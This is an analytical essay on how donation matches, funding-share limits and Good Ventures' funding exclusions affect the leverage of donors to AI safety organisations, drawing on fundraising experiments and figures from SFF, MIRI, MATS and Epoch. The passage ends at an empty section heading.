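Linch guessed that their grants looked about as good in advance as Open Philanthropy's grants in AI safety and community building. If they were only as good as Open Philanthropy's marginal grants, the formula in the previous section gives a multiplier of 1, and the $2 match adds nothing. But Linch was comparing them with Open Philanthropy's grants in general, which should be better than its marginal ones. Habryka thought the first $1.3 million, including matching money, would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many researchers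 from the MATS training programme urgently needed money to continue their work. If those grants did twice as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy's marginal grants, the multiplier would be 4. He was unsure how valuable funding beyond about $2 million would be.

With a $2 match for each donated dollar, the fund's grants need to be only 1.33 times as good as the funder's marginal grant to give the donor a multiplier of 2, and 2.33 times as good to give a multiplier of 5. Coefficient Giving's range therefore looks much easier to achieve. But if the fund's grants were only half as good as the marginal grant, each donated dollar would do net harm.

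A donor's leverage also depended on whether the fund reached its matching cap. LTFF's match filled more than a month early, so if a person who gave $10,000 in September had kept the money, other people's donations would almost certainly have claimed the same $20,000 by the deadline. That donor's gift helped LTFF but probably moved none of Open Philanthropy's money. EAIF was never close to its cap, so a $10,000 gift there brought in another $20,000. The match therefore gave individual donors more leverage at EAIF, even though it raised less money there. In December, EA Funds suggested that people who were roughly indifferent between the two funds, and who thought either was a better use of money than Open Philanthropy's marginal dollar, might prefer EAIF for this reason.

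### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's pledges

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started using Jaan Tallinn's money to offer matches to individual organisations. Under the rules in SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, applicants choose how much of their possible grant to take as a match, when the match expires, and the rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. SFF's allocation formula gives applicants extra weight for accepting a match. Low rates earn the most weight because applicants must then raise more outside money to claim the same pledge.

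Suppose an organisation takes $100,000 entirely as a match. At a rate of 1, it has to raise another $100,000 to claim the pledge, so the organisation ends up with twice what SFF gives. At a rate of 0.25, it has to raise $400,000, and ends up with five times what SFF gives. At a rate of 4 it needs only $25,000. SFF's formula estimates the value of each total, including the chance that the organisation won't claim the whole pledge, and increases the organisation's priority accordingly. (The increase is smaller than these ratios suggest if extra money becomes less useful as the organisation grows.)

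The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $34.33 million, including $9.71 million (28%) in matching money. SFF had already awarded $0.88 million of the matching money through an earlier fast-track programme. The remaining pledges went to 29 organisations, and the last column shows how much they would have to raise to claim the full amount.

| Tallinn's money per outside dollar | Organisations | Pledged | Outside money needed |
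|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 4 | $2,273,000 | $9,092,000 |
| $0.75 | 1 | $206,000 | $275,000 |
| $1 | 22 | $5,775,000 | $5,775,000 |
| $1.50 | 1 | $306,000 | $204,000 |
| $3 | 1 | $270,000 | $90,000 |
| **Total** | **29** | **$8,830,000** | **$15,436,000** |

On paper, $8.8 million of Tallinn's money attracts $15.4 million from other people, but SFF doesn't require the outside money to be new. A gift counts even if the donor promised it before SFF announced the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards. It also counts if the donor has never heard of the match. Foundations and other large funders are eligible. SFF rules out only money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's own funders, and money from any source the applicant has chosen to exclude.

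Four organisations account for 59% of the outside money needed, and at least one of them, FAR.AI, was already good at raising it. FAR.AI must raise about $2.9 million by the end of September 2026 to claim its $719,000 pledge. Unless it excluded its biggest funders from the match, instalments of the $30 million in commitments it raised in 2025 might be enough. In that case the pledge is more or less an ordinary grant, and SFF's formula has rewarded FAR.AI for income it was going to receive anyway.

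The pledges probably make more difference to organisations with little money coming in. Palisade Research (2025), which studies how AI systems might escape human control, had about seven months of funding left in December 2025 and a match worth up to $1,133,000. AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers, had up to $50,000 of a $110,000 pledge left to claim at one point in its campaign. ALTER Israel (2025) told supporters that its basic work was fully funded through most of 2026, but asked for donations anyway so it could claim its match. The pledge was only $22,000, but ALTER might not have asked without it.

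The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* confirms that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept its matching programme in 2026. SFF first expected to distribute $20–40 million that year, but the main round alone has since grown well beyond that, with nearly half the money coming from Moskovitz. If the 2025 rule on funders still applies, Moskovitz's own money, including grants from Good Ventures, would no longer count as outside money for the pledges he helps to pay for. That should make the matches harder to fill and more useful for attracting other donors.

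### MIRI's fundraiser

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran the largest campaign to use one of these pledges. MIRI spent two decades on technical research and now mainly warns the public and governments about superintelligent AI. In December 2025, it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). Under the matching pledge, SFF would give only as much as other donors did, up to $1.6 million.

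MIRI's 2025 fundraiser had received $514,853 by Christmas Eve. It took in another $1,287,584 over the next week, including $582,427 on the last day, and secured the whole match. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says many donors rallied to help it do so. About 350 people gave, and the 195 new donors among them supplied 38% of the money, or roughly $685,000.

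The late rush would make sense if donors cared about the match. But charities often receive a lot of money at the end of December, and MIRI had published a bestselling book that autumn. Nobody knows what it would have raised without the match. Some of the new donors may have switched their giving from other AI safety groups.

A donor looking at the total in mid-December could reasonably have expected each dollar to release another from SFF. MIRI's first count in January was only just over $1.6 million. After it added late cheques, employers' contributions and other payments, the total was $1,802,437, about $200,000 more than it needed. So no single gift smaller than that surplus affected the match. Donors couldn't have known this, so the chance of releasing extra money was still a sensible reason to give.

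In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Donations and the match had come to about $3.2 million on the first count, so this gift was close to the remaining shortfall. If the public had given another $500,000 in December, the anonymous donor might have given $500,000 less. Such offsetting would have cancelled out the extra donations even though the SFF match was genuine.

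Moskovitz then gave MIRI $10 million, more than five times what the December donors gave combined. MIRI doesn't report that he attached any matching condition, or that the public's support influenced him.

### Tallinn's condition for Lightcone Commons

Tallinn used a different kind of match in 2026. Lightcone Commons, the scheme through which several funders share advice and costs, listed $10 million from him for its first round on condition that others put in $10 million. None of his money would be released until others had given the full amount, so their last $100,000 would release all of it.

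The other funders on the provisional list were Moskovitz with about $5 million, two anonymous donors with at least $3 million and $2 million, LTFF and the ARM Fund (another AI safety fund) with about $2 million each, and two people giving about $300,000 between them. If those promises, which total about $14.3 million, held, Tallinn's condition was already met when Habryka launched the scheme, and a new donor's gift would not have released any of Tallinn's money. Moskovitz was the only funder who could have taken the total below $10 million by withdrawing alone. Funders could still withdraw until they locked in their final amounts, so the list doesn't prove that they met the condition.

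Even then, little of this money was new to AI safety. Moskovitz, LTFF and the ARM Fund accounted for about $9 million of it, and all three already funded the field. The condition may have helped persuade them to share a platform, which could improve their grants without increasing total funding.

### Are these matches real?

Charity evaluators have long been suspicious of matching. GiveWell advised donors in 2011 not to let matching offers affect their giving, because the person offering the match would usually have donated the money anyway. A charity that advertises such a match tells donors that each dollar they give will add two dollars to its funds, when it will add only one. The charity has little reason to check whether it would have received the matching money anyway, because the offer is useful to it either way.

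This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the AI safety offers. Open Philanthropy withheld most of the money it had offered EAIF when donations fell short, at least until late December, and SFF pays only after receiving copies of donation receipts. But an offer can be accurate about what the recipient will get and still mislead donors about the good they will do. Open Philanthropy would have spent the unclaimed money on other longtermist grants, and Tallinn could have given his to another organisation in the same field. A donor who thinks MIRI and Palisade are equally good gains nothing by moving a dollar of Tallinn's money from one to the other.

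Zabel's announcement is a good model for matching offers because she told donors in it where the money would otherwise go. She also said the match shouldn't be read as a strong endorsement of the two funds. Open Philanthropy wanted outsiders to judge the funds, and would let their donations decide how much it gave. GiveWell had disliked matching in 2015 because of this loss of control, but Open Philanthropy accepted it in 2023 because it was worried about its own blind spots.

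SFF defends its pledges on similar grounds. It wants to defer partly to other donors about how much an organisation should receive, and to help organisations depend less on SFF. Those are good reasons to offer a match even if it attracts no new money, but they are weaker when the outside money comes from an existing grant that nobody reconsidered.

### Evidence from fundraising experiments

None of these cases has a control group, so the best evidence on whether matches persuade people to give comes from ordinary charities. Economists have tested matches by sending different fundraising letters to people chosen at random.

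Dean Karlan and John List ran the best-known experiment and published it in 2007 as *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* A liberal American nonprofit wrote to about 50,000 previous donors. A third received a normal appeal, and the rest received an offer to match each dollar with $1, $2 or $3. The match offer increased the proportion who gave from 1.8% to 2.2% and raised donations per letter by about 19%, from 81 cents to 97 cents, not counting the matching money. The $3 match worked no better than the $1 match.

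The matches brought in new money, but not much for their size. If a lead donor pays the full match at a rate of $1 per dollar given, they spend 97 cents to attract about 16 cents that people wouldn't otherwise have given. At $3 per dollar, they spend $2.91 for about the same 16 cents. A funder who mainly wants to attract new donations should therefore offer a low rate, as SFF's formula encourages applicants to do.

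Announcing a lead gift without conditions might raise more than offering it as a match. *Matched fundraising*, a 2011 paper by Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul, compared the two approaches. The Bavarian State Opera wrote to 14,000 regular attendees about a project for disadvantaged children. Donors gave €74 on average when the letter mentioned no lead donor, and €132 when it said that someone had already given €60,000. When the letter offered the same donor's money as a match, they gave an average of €101 at 50 cents per euro and €92 at one euro per euro. Some apparently decided that the match let them reach the amount they had in mind with less of their own money.

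Daniel Rondeau and List reached a similar conclusion in *Matching and challenge gifts to charity*, a 2008 paper on an experiment with 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada. Announcing an unconditional lead gift increased donations, but offering a match did not.

List and David Lucking-Reiley had already shown that a larger lead gift can greatly increase other donations. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), they asked 3,000 households to help buy computers for a university research centre. Donations were nearly six times as high when the centre already had 67% of the cost as when it had 10%. Promising to refund everyone if the campaign missed its goal increased donations by about 20%. Part of the explanation is that a computer is useless until it is fully paid for, so people prefer to give when the campaign is likely to succeed. Some AI safety projects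 are similar, such as a new institute that can't open without a minimum budget, but a research group can usually do something useful with half the money it wants.

A lead gift is also a sign to other donors that somebody with a lot at stake thinks the charity is good. Karlan and List tested this in *How can Bill and Melinda Gates increase other people's donations to fund public goods?* (2020). A development charity raised more when it named the Gates Foundation as the source of a match than when it described the donor as anonymous, and the difference continued after the match ended. Open Philanthropy had a comparable reputation among people interested in AI safety. It may have weakened the most persuasive part of its 2023 matching offer by warning donors not to treat the match as a strong endorsement.

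I would not expect the percentages to carry over.

The average gift in Karlan and List's 2007 experiment was about $45, and many of those donors may have barely thought about the match. A foundation deciding on $5 million can ask the matching funder what will happen to unclaimed money, and it will notice whether the match is $1 or $3 for each dollar it gives. Because there are so few large funders, one person's decision can also outweigh a campaign's entire effect on the average donor, as Moskovitz's gift to MIRI did. The results are more relevant to the 350 people who gave to MIRI in December, or to wealthy newcomers who can't judge technical research and look for someone who can.

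### Whether large grants drive other money away

The opera experiment suggests that a large unconditional gift attracts other donations, while the theory in the previous section predicts that the gift will replace them. Studies of charities' accounts suggest a third possibility, that the charity stops asking other donors for money.

James Andreoni and Abigail Payne followed more than 8,000 American charities for *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, published in 2011. They estimated that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of its value. Almost all of the fall happened because charities cut back on fundraising after getting the grant, rather than because donors noticed the grant and decided that the charity needed them less.

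*Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, a 2014 British study co-written by Sarah Smith, compared charities that won grants from National Lottery money with applicants that didn't. This comparison is better than most because both groups wanted the money. On the whole, the grants didn't reduce the winners' other income. Small charities benefited most, and the gains could last for several years after the award.

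*Government support and charitable donations*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers, found that an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by an average of 64 cents in experiments but increased them by 6 cents in studies of real giving. People in the experiments usually know exactly how much the government is giving, while most real donors have little idea, so it makes sense that real donors react less. The large funders in AI safety are more like the people in the experiments, because they follow each other's grants and often talk to each other.

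Donors may see a gift from Good Ventures as a stronger sign of quality than a government grant, but the effect on fundraising is easy to recognise in AI safety. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 meant that MIRI didn't need to run a fundraiser for six years, and by 2025 it didn't know how many of its past supporters would still give. It had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, until the $2.9 million and $10 million gifts arrived. Those gifts let MIRI hire with more confidence and let its staff spend that time on their main work, but they also remove much of the pressure to find new donors. SFF's pledge had the opposite effect, because MIRI could get the $1.6 million only by raising money from other donors, and 195 of those donors had not given before.

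## Limits on how much of a budget one funder may supply

Coefficient Giving describes a match that needs no written terms, unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures. A grantee that has reached its limit can't take more from Good Ventures until somebody else gives more, so $1 from another donor can release about $1 from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving doesn't name these grantees or give their limits.

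A *funding-share limit* is a rule or target that caps how much of an organisation's income may come from one source. Such a limit could explain why a dominant funder has left a good project short of money. If the funder wants to give more but can't, another donor's dollar could do much more good there than the next dollar the funder spends elsewhere.

### How much an outside dollar releases

Suppose an organisation takes at most a share *c* of its income from its dominant funder. If the funder gives *G* and everyone else gives *X*, the limit is:

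*G* ≤ *c*(*G* + *X*)

Collecting the *G* terms on one side gives *G*(1 − *c*) ≤ *cX*, and therefore:

*G* ≤ *X* × *c*/(1 − *c*)

Each outside dollar lets the funder give up to *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars more. This is the *r* in the earlier formula for the multiplier, the change in the funder's grant for each dollar that someone else gives. Substituting it into that formula gives:

**multiplier = 1 + (*v* − 1)/(1 − *c*)**

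As before, *v* is the value of a dollar at the project compared with the funder's marginal dollar.

| Limit (*c*) | Released per outside dollar | Multiplier if *v* = 1 | Multiplier if *v* = 1.5 | Multiplier if *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.67 | 1 | 1.83 | 2.67 |
| 50% | $1.00 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | $4.00 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |

Coefficient Giving's figure of about $1 therefore implies targets close to 50%. At 50%, a project only has to be 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant to reach the bottom of the claimed range of 2 to 5, and 3 times as good to reach the top.

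A looser limit gives an outside donor more leverage. An organisation with an 80% limit needs only a little outside money, so each outside dollar lets the main funder give a large grant. But the organisation is also more likely to have that money already, in which case the limit has no effect.

A limit also multiplies losses. If a donor who gives $1 million a year leaves, an organisation at a 50% limit loses $2 million a year, and one at an 80% limit loses $5 million.

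### When it releases nothing

A hypothetical organisation can use $10 million well, and one funder may supply at most 50% of its budget. A dominant funder is willing to pay for anything other donors don't. If the others give $3 million, the funder can give $3 million, which leaves the organisation $4 million short. Each further $1 million from the others brings in $1 million from the funder, until the others have given $5 million and the organisation has its $10 million. The organisation then has no further use for money, so an extra outside gift only replaces the funder's, and *r* drops from 1 to −1. A donor who doesn't know the organisation's budget can't tell whether their gift will bring in the funder's money or replace it.

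The limit also has no effect if the funder doesn't want to give more. Suppose it has settled on a grant of $2 million while others give $3 million. Its share is 40%, and another $1 million from an outside donor would lower that to 33% without changing the grant. The donor's gift may still be a good one, but its multiplier is only *v*.

The funder and the organisation might instead ignore the limit. Faced with a $4 million shortfall, they could agree that the funder will give $7 million this year. An outside gift of $1 million would then save the funder $1 million. If the chance of such a waiver is *p*, an outside dollar attracts an average of (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, dollars from the funder under a 50% limit. With a 25% chance of a waiver, the implicit match is worth 50 cents. With a 50% chance, it is worth nothing. Above 50%, the outside gift displaces more of the funder's money than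 it attracts, on average.

A funder that refuses to supply more than half of an organisation's *income* gives more when others do, but one that pays half of the organisation's *funding gap* is splitting, and its grant doesn't depend on other people's gifts. Karnofsky has said that Open Philanthropy sometimes estimated how much money was available from every funder who might support an organisation, then paid its own proportion, often around two thirds. That share depends on what other funders *could* give, so an outside donation releases no extra money, whereas a two-thirds limit on income would release $2 per outside dollar.

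An outside dollar's effect on the field's total funding also depends on where it comes from. If a donor moves $1 million from one organisation to another, and both are at a 50% limit, the second can accept $1 million more from Good Ventures and the first has to accept $1 million less. The donor may have improved the mix of projects, but the total that Good Ventures can give the two organisations stays the same.

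### The version in American tax law

Some organisations face a legal limit in addition to any they set themselves. An American charity that relies on donations normally has to pass a *public support test* to remain a public charity. If it fails and doesn't qualify in some other way, it becomes a private foundation.

Under the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS)'s *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), at least a third of the charity's total support over five years (the current year and the previous four) must come from governments, the general public and other public charities. A private donor's gifts count in full towards the total, but they count as public support only up to 2% of it. In the IRS's example, 2% comes to $12,000. A foundation has given $80,000, so $12,000 of that is public support and the other $68,000 only raises the total, which makes the test harder to pass. A married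 couple counts as one donor, so personal gifts from Tuna and Moskovitz would share a single 2% allowance.

Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years from one dominant donor and many small ones. It needs $3.33 million of public support. Only $200,000 of the dominant donor's gifts count toward this, so the small donors must give the other $3.13 million, or about 31% of the total, and the dominant donor can give up to $6.87 million. Each dollar from a small donor allows about $2.20 from the dominant one.

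A second rich donor helps much less. If another foundation gives this charity $2 million, only $200,000 of it counts. Once both foundations are above the 2% allowance and the charity is at its legal limit, each further dollar from the second must replace a dollar from the first. Under a voluntary 50% target, that dollar would instead let the dominant funder give another. A single wealthy newcomer can therefore be enough to meet a voluntary target, but a charity with a tax problem needs something like MIRI's 350 December donors.

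The law is less strict than the one-third figure suggests. A charity doesn't have to pass the one-third test in its first five years, and passing in one year protects its public charity status for the next. It can leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation, meaning a gift from a disinterested donor that is unexpectedly large and would endanger that status. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities are exempt from the 2% cap, so they count in full.

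A charity whose public support is between 10% and a third of its total support can also pass if it persuades the IRS that it really is publicly supported. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* discusses a charity at 15%, which has to show that it normally gets a substantial part of its support from the public or from government. Relevant evidence includes a continuing effort to raise money from the public and a board that represents the public's interests. At the 10% threshold, small donors need to supply only 8% of the total, so the dominant donor can give $11.50 for each dollar they give.

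### What AI safety organisations publish

Few AI safety organisations publish enough to show what share of their money comes from one funder. MATS, which trains new researchers, is an exception. According to its *Financial Transparency*, MATS received about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, of which $20.0 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. In 2024 the same two funders gave $4.0 million of $6.2 million, or 65%.

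The 2025 figure may overstate the share in a normal year, since some of the money could be for later work. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, an unofficial copy of the grant record, lists $23.6 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in May 2025 to cover two years. But even if half of the $20.0 million was for 2026, the 2025 share would still be 92%.

A 50% limit on one funder's share would have cut MATS's 2025 funding by more than 90%. Its other donors gave about $880,000, so it could have accepted only another $880,000 from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, for a total of less than $1.8 million.

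MATS also shows how much the result of the tax test can depend on the route a gift takes. Good Ventures paid it $4.6 million directly in 2025. The remaining $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving that year, and all $4.0 million in 2024, came through the National Philanthropic Trust or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, charities that hold donors' money and pass it on. If those payments count as gifts from public charities, about 85% of MATS's cash donations over the two years were public support. If they were instead attributed to a single donor along with the direct payments, the figure would be about 13%. Funders use intermediaries for many reasons, and nothing in MATS's list suggests that anyone chose them to pass the test. MATS became independent of its previous sponsor only around the start of 2024, so it doesn't have to pass yet.

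Epoch AI, the research group that tracks AI progress, lists its donations of $70,000 or more.

| | From Coefficient Giving | All listed donations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | $4.0M | $6.2M | 65% |
| MATS, 2025 | $20.0M | $20.9M | 96% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | $8.6M | $10.0M | 86% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 to October | $26.1M | $26.7M | 98% |

Epoch's true dependence is somewhat lower, because it also has smaller donors, a Schmidt Sciences grant whose amount it doesn't state, and paying clients such as Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office. Still, since June 2022, Coefficient Giving has supplied about $48 million of the $50 million in donations on Epoch's list. Neither Epoch nor MATS publishes a target alongside these figures, so they may never have wanted one.

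METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, published a numerical limit for a group of donors, not for a single funder. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than 50% of its funding. If METR had been at that limit, a dollar from anyone else would have let it accept nearly a dollar more from AI company employees.

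METR has since replaced the limit with a ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies. With *c* at zero, an outside dollar doesn't allow METR to accept any more money from them. METR had to find other donors, and its supporters now include the Audacious Project (a fundraising scheme run by TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Longview's pooled funds. Coefficient Giving isn't on its list of named funders. METR doesn't say how much each funder gives.

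### How firmly the limits hold

GiveWell has the best-documented limit, which it later relaxed. In 2013 it decided to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20% of its own operating budget. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) raised this to 50% for the costs of the Open Philanthropy Project, which was then still part of GiveWell, and kept 20% for its work on top charities. The project, which was the work that most interested Good Ventures, had grown from a small part of GiveWell's expenses to about half, so the change raised the overall cap to roughly 35%.

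GiveWell's *What If We Have Extra?* explains that, under the current rule, no donor may cover more than 20% of GiveWell's projected operating expenses in a year, and that GiveWell spends anything above that on grants to health programmes. Between 2018 and 2023, GiveWell moved more than $140 million out of its unrestricted funds under this rule and a separate one on excess reserves. That was more than twice what it spent on its own operations. GiveWell could turn away operating money without shrinking because it had many other donors.

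GiveWell's limit also creates no implicit match, because it is a share of planned *expenses*. If GiveWell plans to spend $20 million, one donor can cover $4 million, whether other donors have given $5 million or $15 million. Another donor's gift raises the limit only if GiveWell expands its budget in response.

Open Philanthropy itself was less strict. Karnofsky said in an earlier interview that supplying more than half of an organisation's money made him and his colleagues nervous, but that they had no rule against it. They already did so for many organisations in effective altruism, and sometimes supplied 95%. He thought that other donors to these organisations got some multiplier, but less than one-for-one. The formula for waivers predicts the same result if the limit is sometimes waived.

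Both the organisation and its dominant funder have a reason to make a limit sound firmer than it is. The organisation can tell donors that their money counts twice, and the funder gets help with the cost. Neither has to be dishonest. An organisation can sincerely want to get only 50% of its budget from one funder and still accept 96% when the alternative is firing most of its staff. A donor who wants to know whether the match is real can ask what happened the last time outside money fell short. The limit was a real constraint if the organisation turned down a grant or cut its plans. If the dominant funder covered the difference instead, the limit was closer to a hope, and the next outside gift may only save that funder money.

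Until recently, the field as a whole couldn't have kept Coefficient Giving's share to 50%. On Manifund's figures, other funders gave $157 million in 2025. If every recipient had insisted on the limit, Coefficient Giving could have given at most the same amount, about $250 million less than it did. For 2026, Manifund expects the others to give about $850 million and Coefficient Giving $1 billion, which would leave only about $150 million over the limit, provided the other money went to the right organisations. Recipients can now be much stricter about their targets. But as more of them reach those targets comfortably, fewer outside dollars will allow Good Ventures to give more.

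## Work that the dominant funder leaves out

A funding-share limit only matters at organisations that Good Ventures wants to support. Where Good Ventures gives nothing, the multiplier is *v*, the value of a dollar there relative to Good Ventures' marginal dollar. *v* can be high if Good Ventures gives nothing for reasons other than the quality of the work.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

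In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and that, by default, it would not enter new areas in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures decided this without a recommendation from Open Philanthropy's staff. It admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

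These are small percentages of a large budget. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and 10% of that is about $17 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended about $15 million for AI in its 2024 round. A cut that barely showed in Good Ventures' totals could therefore have been as large as everything SFF recommended for AI that year.

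Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it was leaving. In a forum post also titled *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this area, so Good Ventures was mostly declining to enter it rather than leaving it. An anonymous commenter added wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing, but gave no source.

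The withdrawal also affected the rationalist community, a loose network of people who study how to reason better and who were among the first to worry about advanced AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, led by Oliver Habryka, runs the community's main website, LessWrong, and a conference venue in Berkeley. Lightcone began losing funding before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* lists $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work other than LessWrong and some exploratory projects. By mid-2024 Habryka understood that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone at all.

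No single funder replaced Open Philanthropy when it stopped funding Lightcone Infrastructure. In *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lightcone asked donors for about $2 million to keep going for another year, more than the roughly $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had been giving.

Digital minds research found new backers more easily. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost Good Ventures' support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals, and probably some money for digital minds as well. The Navigation Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, promised to keep the insect work going through 2026. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic offered fellowships and project grants, which Longview announced in *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities*. Longview's later *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, covered the legal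 position of AI systems as well as their possible consciousness.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Answering questions under Berger's post, Moskovitz wrote that he and his colleagues had come to treat money as almost infinite, and had wrongly assumed that everything else a funder needs was infinite too. He said energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". (The forum now shows his comments as anonymous because he later deleted his account.)

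Every area he funded used up some of these, even areas he didn't feel strongly about. He gave insect welfare as an example. After thinking about it for a long time, he was still not convinced that it deserved attention he could give to chickens, cows or pigs, and he wanted someone who believed in it to take over. He was willing to accept this where he had more conviction. For example, his political giving in the United States made him anxious about retribution, but he was continuing it that year.

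He also felt responsible for what his grantees did later. In 2019 he and Tuna made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker, which could then fund unusual work without involving him. His team told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway, and he thought they were right.

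Many readers summed this up as a fear of bad publicity. Moskovitz objected to that description several times. He said he didn't want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed, whether or not anyone else noticed.

He said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if funding it seemed to have positive expected value. This matters for the multiplier because when a funder turns down work that it thinks is worth the money, another donor can find a bargain without disagreeing with the funder.

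### Habryka's objection

Habryka argued that Good Ventures' policy worked as a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions" that people might arrive at while pursuing the aims Moskovitz shared, and wasn't simply a focus on fewer priorities. Lightcone was ineligible even though it worked on reducing the risk from AI, which was still one of Good Ventures' main aims. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk and ignore its connections.

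Moskovitz answered that he had first tried a more selective approach. It failed because he couldn't tell, when approving grants, which would later cause trouble. He didn't have time to get to know everyone in the community, and he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to rely on it. So he had made the cuts in "broad strokes". Habryka thought this was a reasonable summary but wished the announcement had been clearer about it.

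In 2025 Habryka gave a longer account on a podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He claimed that a project had to be *obviously* free of reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The host warned listeners that the episode was one-sided, because Open Philanthropy had sent a written response instead of a guest. One commenter thought Moskovitz's objection to the rationalists was mainly moral, but admitted knowing little about the background.

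Whatever its motive, a funder leaves better opportunities for other donors when it excludes a whole category of work, including the best projects, than when it judges each project separately and rejects mostly those it thinks are weak. Berger agreed with Habryka that his staff would be unable to make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, but he wouldn't call that share "huge".

Donors still have to find those grants. Berger's post invited other funders to get in touch, and he expected the opportunities left for them to look stronger than before. Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy could advise a new donor without also thinking about Moskovitz's reputation. He thought a donor with more than about $200 million should hire some of Open Philanthropy's staff and set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz hoped additional donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of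 him, and said he would be happy to leave its board.

### How exclusion raises the value of a dollar

Suppose two areas of AI safety have equally good projects. The first is open to every funder and gets $40 million, while the second gets $10 million from other donors because Good Ventures won't consider it. The second area will run out of money while it still has unfunded projects better than the last ones funded in the first.

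How much better depends on how quickly returns diminish. A common assumption is that the value of an extra dollar falls as total funding, *F*, rises:

marginal value is proportional to *F*^(−η)

If η (the Greek letter eta) is 0, the hundredth million does as much good as the first. If it is 1, doubling the funding halves the value of the next dollar. When the excluded area gets a share *a* of what it would have received with everyone taking part, the value of an extra dollar there, compared with the open area, is:

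***v* = (1/*a*)^η**

| Share of the money within reach (*a*) | η = 0.3 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

In late 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had just served as a recommender in SFF's grant round. He guessed that the groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund, or wouldn't fully fund, had access to about 25% of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that these groups faced a funding bar in that round 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did.

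The 25% row of the table gives exactly this range as η goes from 0.3 to 0.8. Todd's two figures are therefore consistent with each other at ordinary rates of diminishing returns, but that doesn't confirm either of them. They are one recommender's estimates from one round, and he was writing for himself, not for SFF. If he was right, exclusion alone could bring a donor into the lower part of Coefficient Giving's range of 2 to 5.

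Todd's list also combined several kinds of exclusion. Some of the work was excluded for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as political campaigns, which foundations aren't allowed to support, and think tanks outside the United States that don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. The list also included organisations that Open Philanthropy had placed below its funding bar, such as most of those doing "agent foundations", a mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. A donor gets a large multiplier from funding one of these organisations only if Open Philanthropy has misjudged it.

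The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was receiving nothing from Open Philanthropy in 2024. SFF gave it $1.1 million, plus $1.6 million to its political arm, and Todd thought both could use more money.

A gift to such a group might lead SFF to give it less. This would reduce the gift's effect less than a similar cut by Good Ventures, because SFF would spend the saved money at its own margin. Suppose a dollar does twice as much good at SFF's margin as at Good Ventures'. If a donor gives $1 to an excluded group and SFF moves $1 of its own funding from that group to another excluded group, the multiplier is still 2. It falls towards 1 only if SFF moves the dollar to something that Good Ventures would have paid for.

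### What has changed since 2024

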